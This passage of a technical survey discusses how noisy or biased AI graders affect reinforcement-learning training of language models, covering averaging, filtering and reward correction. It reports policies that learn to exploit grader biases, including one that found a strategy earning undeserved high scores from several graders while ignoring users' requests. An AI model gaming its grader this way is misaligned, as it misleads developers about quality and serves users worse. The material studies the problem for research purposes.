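| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
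| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. In both tasks, the policy exploited a bias sooner when the feature the grader favored was correlated with response quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality makes such a feature more common at first, so the policy encounters the bonus more often.

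Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage in both tasks. This fits Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where triggers that went with wrong answers did the most damage if they spread. The evidence is thin, with three exploited biases per task and one policy, but it suggests a trial run of 200 or 300 steps could miss the worst bias.

After exploitation began, the feature's frequency typically rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The planted format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but had little effect on how fast the feature then spread.

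### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied graders without planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to check rubric criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses but did not influence training.

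The errors of GPT-4o-mini, the weak rubric grader from the previous section, looked tolerable before training. Its medical error rates gave a J of 0.83 there, but those rates are shares of all verdicts, so the true J is lower, about 0.63 if 30% of the criteria were really met.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training grader the whole panel rejected, weighting each criterion as the rubric did. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

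Random errors may explain some of the starting level of 39%, because a criterion counts as newly credited whenever its verdict changes from "no" to "yes", which can happen without any learning. The increase could also occur without exploitation, since the share of wrong credits goes up when the policy runs out of real improvements. But the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

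A larger policy did not avoid the problem. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same increase in wrong credits when GPT-4o-mini was the grader.

### Three causes that look alike

When the reward rises and quality doesn't, the cause may be one grader's idiosyncratic error, an error that all graders share, or a rubric that asks for the wrong thing. The training curve can look the same in all three cases. Disagreement between graders helps with only one of them:

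| Cause | Would another grader with the same rubric disagree? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic error | Yes, and increasingly during training | Scores from another grader |
| Shared error | No | People's judgements or another outside standard |
| Wrong rubric | No | Judging the responses without the rubric |

Response length shows how the causes can mix. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with different graders. The model's responses averaged 1,610 characters before training. Afterwards they averaged 3,016 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader, 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini, 4,260 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4,742 with GPT-OSS-120B. Because the rubrics were the same, the differences in length come from the graders, apart from chance variation between runs. Responses grew longer with all four graders,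 which could be because the graders share a preference for length or because the rubrics reward including more. The comparison can't separate the two.

To detect the exploitation of one grader's idiosyncratic error, a developer can have a second grader score samples of the policy's responses throughout training and compare the two graders' average scores. A growing gap between the averages is a useful warning, even if one grader is consistently more severe than the other. If both graders have independent errors of 1.2 points, the average gap over 300 responses has a standard error of only 0.1 points, so a change of half a point would stand out.

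The warning fails if the second grader has the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the cases of wrongly given credit by cause. GPT-4o-mini had about seven times as many cases as GPT-OSS-120B, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Both graders gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for content that the response only implied, and for statements on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

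Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a much more serious shared error. They trained Qwen3 models of different sizes to reproduce the scores of a reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these models scored responses immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used these graders to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds of grader agreed with the reference about equally well, with an alpha of 0.88 for the 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning and 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter grader with reasoning.

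Policies trained with the non-reasoning graders of every size eventually scored poorly with the reference. Larger graders only delayed the decline. Comparing the training grader's scores with the reference's revealed this familiar pattern of overoptimisation.

When policies were trained with the reasoning graders, the reference's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned a strategy that earned undeserved high scores from both its grader and the reference. Changing the reference's instructions to guard against the strategy didn't help.

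The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the grader, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons with a baseline model, a higher win rate than Gemini 2.5's. Policies based on two Qwen models didn't do as well on that benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model. Still, a developer who compared the three graders' scores would have found that all three rated the policy as excellent.

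Part of this error may have come from how the graders learned. The reasoning graders had copied the reference grader's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu, Yu and colleagues left out the step of copying the reasoning, the resulting policies scored badly with the reference grader, as did policies trained with non-reasoning graders. Copying the reasoning may therefore have passed on the reference grader's weaknesses, so that both graders failed in the same cases.

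If the rubric is wrong, graders can agree because they are all applying it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on accuracy, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

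The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things a response should include and 8.6% on things it should avoid or get right. Training raised the share of the first group that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is consistent with the policy learning to add whatever the rubric might ask for, but the researchers didn't test that explanation by changing the weights.

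A stronger grader reduced the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions, but couldn't remove the part caused by the rubric. The judgements made without a rubric also came from AI graders, which may mark down long answers more or less than human readers would.

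## Which remedies reduce the noise, and which only hide it

A stronger grader makes fewer errors, but using one for a whole training run can be expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest run for a computer-using agent, with 200 updates of 16 tasks and 16 attempts each, needs 51,200 verdicts. These would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 from a 9-billion-parameter grader they trained themselves. Developers therefore also try to get more out of the graders they can afford by averaging several scores, discarding doubtful ones, changing the grading instructions or adjusting the policy update. Some of these remedies remove errors, but others only hide the disagreement that would have revealed them.

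### Averaging several scores

Suppose k graders score the same response. Each grader's error has variance σ², and any two graders' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², so the average has an error variance of

[ kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² ] / k² = σ²( r + (1 − r)/k )

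More graders shrink only the second term. The first, rσ², is the error they share, and it stays the same size however many there are. Setting the result equal to σ²/n, the error variance of n independent graders, gives the panel's number of effective votes:

n = k / ( 1 + (k − 1)r )

Nine graders whose errors have a correlation r of 0.44 are equivalent to 1.99 independent votes, and adding more such graders cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.3.

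The same formula covers regrading if r is the share of one grader's error that stays the same each time it regrades a response. In Sunkavalli's essay data, that share was 65%. The table applies the formula to the running example of a GRPO group of eight, with a true spread of 0.6 points and a grader error of 1.2 points. It shows how often a response one standard deviation from the group mean gets an advantage with the right sign.

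| Scores averaged | 1 | 3 | 9 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent graders (r = 0) | 70% | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| Graders with partly shared errors (r = 0.44) | 70% | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| One grader, regrading (r = 0.65) | 70% | 73% | 74% | 75% |

The value of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families overlap. Three of the four tests used questions about whether one statement follows from another or best explains it, and 100 people labeled each question. The fourth used pairs of responses from RewardBench. Kohli also calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the models' errors were independent.

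| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single grader | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single grader slightly understates the panel's value, because finding that grader requires correct labels. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. A panel is therefore useful to a developer who doesn't know which grader to trust, though running several graders is expensive.

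Choosing graders from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The most similar pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the graders to reason in writing raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Even when all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene method (1979) estimates each grader's error rates from the votes and weights the graders accordingly. It closed about 11% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI, but did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI. Errors that most graders share look like correct answers to the method, so it can give more weight to the graders that make them.

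CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2025), is designed to model the shared errors directly. Kohli cites a reduction of up to 25% in aggregation error, and Gupta and Joshi report that CARE beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two short phrases that fool many graders. Scores alone can't separate quality from shared error, so any such method has to assume something about how the two differ, and its results depend on that assumption. Kohli expects CARE to have the same limit as other methods but didn't test it. Neither team trained a policy on the combined votes.

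Sun and colleagues also found that voting added little. On recordings of computer-using agents, a majority vote of three top graders was about one point more accurate than the best single grader, at several times the cost. At least one grader in their pool was right on 99% of recordings, but this is weak evidence that a better voting rule could do much better. With only two possible verdicts, a pool of one grader that always returns "pass" and another that always returns "fail" would score 100% on the same measure.

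Researchers tried the same idea earlier with reward models. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yan and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble of reward models to estimate how uncertain each reward was, and that other researchers penalised uncertain rewards. These methods guard against errors that make the reward models disagree, but when all the models overrate a response, their scores agree and the reward looks certain.

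A panel may be more useful against exploitation than against noise. In the earlier example, a grader gave a 1-point bonus for a feature that lowered quality by 0.5 points, and training multiplied the feature's odds by 148. Adding two graders without this bias lowers the average bonus to 0.33 points, which is less than the harm, so training makes the feature rarer, multiplying its odds by 0.19. This works only for a bias that most of the panel lacks.

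By the same formula, combining different kinds of checker should also help, because their errors should correlate less. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, where rule-based checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. A small language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. They add that *TinyV* doesn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers, an error that a policy could learn to exploit.

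### Using the grader's uncertainty

Direct-RLAIF averages a grader's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which keeps information that a single answer discards. In an example from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), the grader's most probable score for each of two stories is 5 out of 5, but their average scores are 3.84 and 3.31.

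In tests of four graders on RewardBench and MT-Bench, the average score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored responses separately on a nine-point scale without written reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. The most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the averages favoured the better response in about 70% of those ties.

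Averaging the distribution has the same effect as regrading a response an unlimited number of times, but takes only one call. It therefore removes repeat noise and rounding, but not the grader's stable errors. If the grader reasons in writing first, the distribution reflects only that one chain of reasoning, and another attempt could produce a different distribution. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning made the distributions much narrower. With the averaging method, graders that gave scores did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

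All of these tests used fixed data. The first direct-RLAIF experiments trained on averaged scores but did not compare them with single answers. In GRPO, breaking ties lets more groups contribute to learning, but it also creates very small score differences that group scaling turns into full-sized updates. About 30% of the ties would be broken in the wrong direction. Using a fixed scale instead of group scaling would limit the damage.

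Soft labels apply the same idea to preference pairs. If three of four graders prefer response 1, the label is 0.75 instead of 1. When a reward model is trained on this label, the gradient on the score gap Δ is proportional to 0.75 − σ(Δ). This expression equals 0.25 at a gap of zero, half its value for a label of 1, and falls to zero when the gap reaches log 3, or about 1.1 points. A two-two split produces no gradient unless the reward model scores one response higher than the other.

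The fraction of votes overstates how certain a label should be when graders share errors. A unanimous vote by Kohli's nine graders would give a label of 1, which would push the gap up without limit, but such votes were right only 90.9% of the time on MNLI. A label of 0.909 would stop the gap at 2.3 points. A developer needs some correct labels to find the right number.

### Dropping disputed pairs

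Many developers discard pairs on which graders disagree or give nearly equal scores. In the earlier example, two graders each make independent errors on 29% of pairs, so they agree on 59%. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree cuts the error rate to 14%.

The filter needs two gradings per pair and discards 41% of the pairs, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. By the rule that a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, the filtered set is worth 1.7 times as much as the full set with one label per pair. Labelling twice as many pairs once each would take the same number of gradings and be worth 2 times as much. Filtering random errors therefore makes sense mainly when new pairs are hard to get.

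The filter also changes which pairs remain. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with each grader right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 65% of the time. The filter drops about 10% of the easy pairs and 46% of the hard ones, and 22% of the labels on the remaining hard pairs are still wrong. As a policy improves, its responses become harder to tell apart, so the filter removes the comparisons that training needs most.

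A filter that drops pairs on which the two graders disagree keeps every pair on which both make the same mistake. If these pairs are 5% of the original data and the filter drops a third of the rest, they make up about 7% of what remains, even though the graders agree on all of it.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives an idea of what developers discard when they drop disputed decisions. Six graders judged whether each of 624 citations in a long report was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, including 42% of the relevance decisions, and a human reviewer settled each dispute. Individual graders matched the reviewer on 38% to 85% of the disputed relevance decisions and 43% to 67% of the disputed support decisions. These rates are low partly because they cover only disputed decisions, and at least one grader has to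 be wrong on each of those.

Much of the disagreement came from an unclear relevance criterion, which the researchers could fix. Relevance depended partly on whether the source supported the claim, so graders split on on-topic sources that contradicted it. A clearer criterion could settle many of these cases, whereas dropping them would have left the rubric unclear.

A good grader overall was not necessarily good on disputed items. In a separate comparison of eight graders, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at judging citation support on the full set, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook it on the disputed items. The scores combined precision with recall, so graders that erred in opposite directions could score about the same. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 on the full set and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of valid citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. A policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B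 as its grader might learn to cite less.

The paper suggests reducing noise by selecting graders that agree closely with each other, but in its own results the two graders that agreed most, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the two lowest scores for judging support. However, the differences between graders on that criterion were within the margin of error.

Filtering can still help build a grader. Sun and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model on the roughly 85% of recordings where several strong graders were nearly unanimous, then trained it further on failed attempts that looked like successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, rose from 79.4% to 86.3% on the full test and from 55.9% to 61.9% on hard cases. They did not train a version on unfiltered labels, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from filtering.

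Filtering has also worked during policy training. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes filtering out responses whose rewards were likely to be unreliable, and reports gains of 7.9% on HumanEval and 10.0% on a set of LeetCode contest problems, but only 0.7% on MBPP, another programming test. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which a model trained on the majority answer among its own attempts and a second checker assessed those attempts. Weighting the votes by the checker's verdicts improved results in all 15 comparisons, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were right. Using the same verdicts to discard attempts made results worse.

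### Changing the grading procedure

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether changes to the grading procedure that improve the judgements also improve the policy. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, using either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. Their baseline was the common procedure described earlier, in which the grader judges one criterion per call and writes a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict. They changed one part of this procedure at a time and tested each policy on two benchmarks, which gave 16 comparisons per change.

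Ratings from 0 to 10 produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. With that grader, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings the researchers checked, but they were more repeatable in most settings and produced fewer ties. GRPO can apparently train a better policy with a slightly less accurate grader that separates more responses than with a more accurate one that gives many of them the same score.

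Having the grader give its verdict before its critique also helped. This order gave the best policy in 12 of the 16 settings, with the clearest gains for the weaker grader. In one case, the policy's score on science questions rose from 0.302 to 0.346. The researchers suggest that writing a poor critique first can lead a weak grader to a wrong verdict. This fits the finding that written reasoning often made averaged scores less accurate.

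However, a critique that follows the verdict can't influence it, because a language model writes in order. Asking for the verdict alone should give nearly the same rewards, but doing so gave the best policy in only three settings. The difference must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance, and small gains from reordering may have the same causes.

Checking all the criteria in one call saves the most money, since a rubric with seven criteria then needs one call instead of seven. But it gave better policies in only six of the 16 comparisons and made the grader less accurate in seven of eight settings. When the criteria were checked together, the weaker grader accepted more of them, especially those in the first part of the list. GPT-OSS-20B was affected much less.

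Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the final policies and, in the test of judgement quality, was one of three models whose majority vote defined a correct judgement. Any errors it shares with GPT-OSS-20B could have made GPT-OSS-20B look like a better grader than it is in both tests.

Other work also shows a weak link between better judgements and better policies. Gupta and Joshi describe a trained checker for mathematics that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the policy by only 0.8 points. They also report that a checklist-based grader from Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. One possible reason is that a checklist turns an instruction into specific questions, on which general polish earns less credit. In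 the travel-plan experiment described earlier, however, a policy trained with a yes-or-no checklist did slightly worse than one trained with overall judgements.

A checklist or shared rubric can also raise agreement without making the scores more accurate. Song and colleagues more than doubled agreement just by giving graders the same five headings. If graders used to overlook different things and now all overlook whatever the rubric leaves out, they share the same error. The scores look less noisy, but averaging across a panel no longer removes the error, and checking against a second grader no longer reveals it.

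A rubric's content can matter more than how consistently graders apply it. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing the meaning of the criteria cut the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, though graders could agree just as well on the reversed rubric as on the original. In another, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubrics came from reference answers and 32.0 when a model wrote them without such answers. Reference answers add outside knowledge that more consistent grading cannot supply.

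### Correcting the update

If a developer knows how often a grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses, the training algorithm can allow for it, much as the robust losses described earlier do for preference labels. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict r, which is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, with

r̂ = ( r − FP ) / J

This correction changes a good response's average reward from 1 − FN to 1 and a bad response's from FP to 0. For the earlier mathematics grader, with an FP of 33.6% and a J of 0.50, an accepted response gets 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. These rewards are right on average, but each one is still wrong whenever the grader's verdict is wrong.

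Subtracting the group mean removes FP and dividing by the standard deviation removes J, so ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use two modified versions. One does not divide by the standard deviation, and the other divides by an estimate of what it would have been without noise.

The first version multiplies every advantage by 1/J. It enlarges the errors as much as the correct part of the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same and no advantage changes sign. Noise had reduced the weight of the reward by a factor of J relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The correction restores that weight, which should let the policy settle at a higher quality. A developer using the usual optimiser could get much the same effect by weakening the penalty.

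The researchers tested this version on school mathematics with two existing reward models:

| Policy | Reward model | J | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

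On programming problems the gains were 1.5 points and 0.1 points.

Some of these gains may be due to chance. As a comparison for the second version, El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the corrected rewards but the ordinary division, which by their algebra is equivalent to no correction. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% in this comparison run. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the gap of almost four points is due to chance. In a test with artificial errors, Llama reached 70.6% with the correction, compared with 65.7% with perfect rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a weaker effective penalty or chance could also explain the higher score.

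The error rates were estimated by setting aside 20% of the training problems and altering half of the correct answers to make them wrong. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, in which case this procedure underestimates false positives.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction needs both error rates and, like the formula above, becomes unstable when J is small, because a J of 0.1 multiplies everything by ten. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. One rate can be enough if each accepted response is given a weight of FN and each rejected response a weight of −(1 − FN). The average weight is then (1 − FN)FN − FN(1 − FN) = 0 for a good response and −J for a bad one, so bad responses become less likely whatever the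 false positive rate, provided J is positive.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules reject. Training with either correction worked better than training without one, and the forward correction remained stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 10.8 points (from 20.4 to 31.2) in a test where a checker wrongly rejected certain formats, but only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

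### When errors depend on the response

Both methods assume that the grader is equally likely to reject any good response and equally likely to accept any bad one. If the grader accepts every response that praises itself, a bad response with self-praise gets the same reward as an accepted good one, because the correction uses only the verdict and average error rates.

Averages also fail when errors depend on the question. Suppose J is 1 on 90% of questions and −0.5 on the other 10%, where the reference answers are wrong. The average J is 0.85, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1.18, including the harmful ones on the questions with wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on their wrong reference answers, and it failed even with the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, only rechecking the answers helped.

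*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a different update for checkers that rarely reject a correct response but accept many wrong ones. The update makes rejected responses less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabelled, so a wrong response that passes gets no direct reinforcement. How well this can work depends on what share of failures the checker catches. Public tests for code caught 82–91%, while a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%. In the second case, making the detected failures less likely frees probability for all other responses, including the roughly nine in ten failures the checker missed.

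A developer can also train the grader to reject a known exploit. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a grader on short inputs that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and the change prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original grader. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the improved graders 9% to 31% of the time.

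Regular use of a trusted checker can limit the damage from errors that nobody has identified. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that the flawed checker rewarded.
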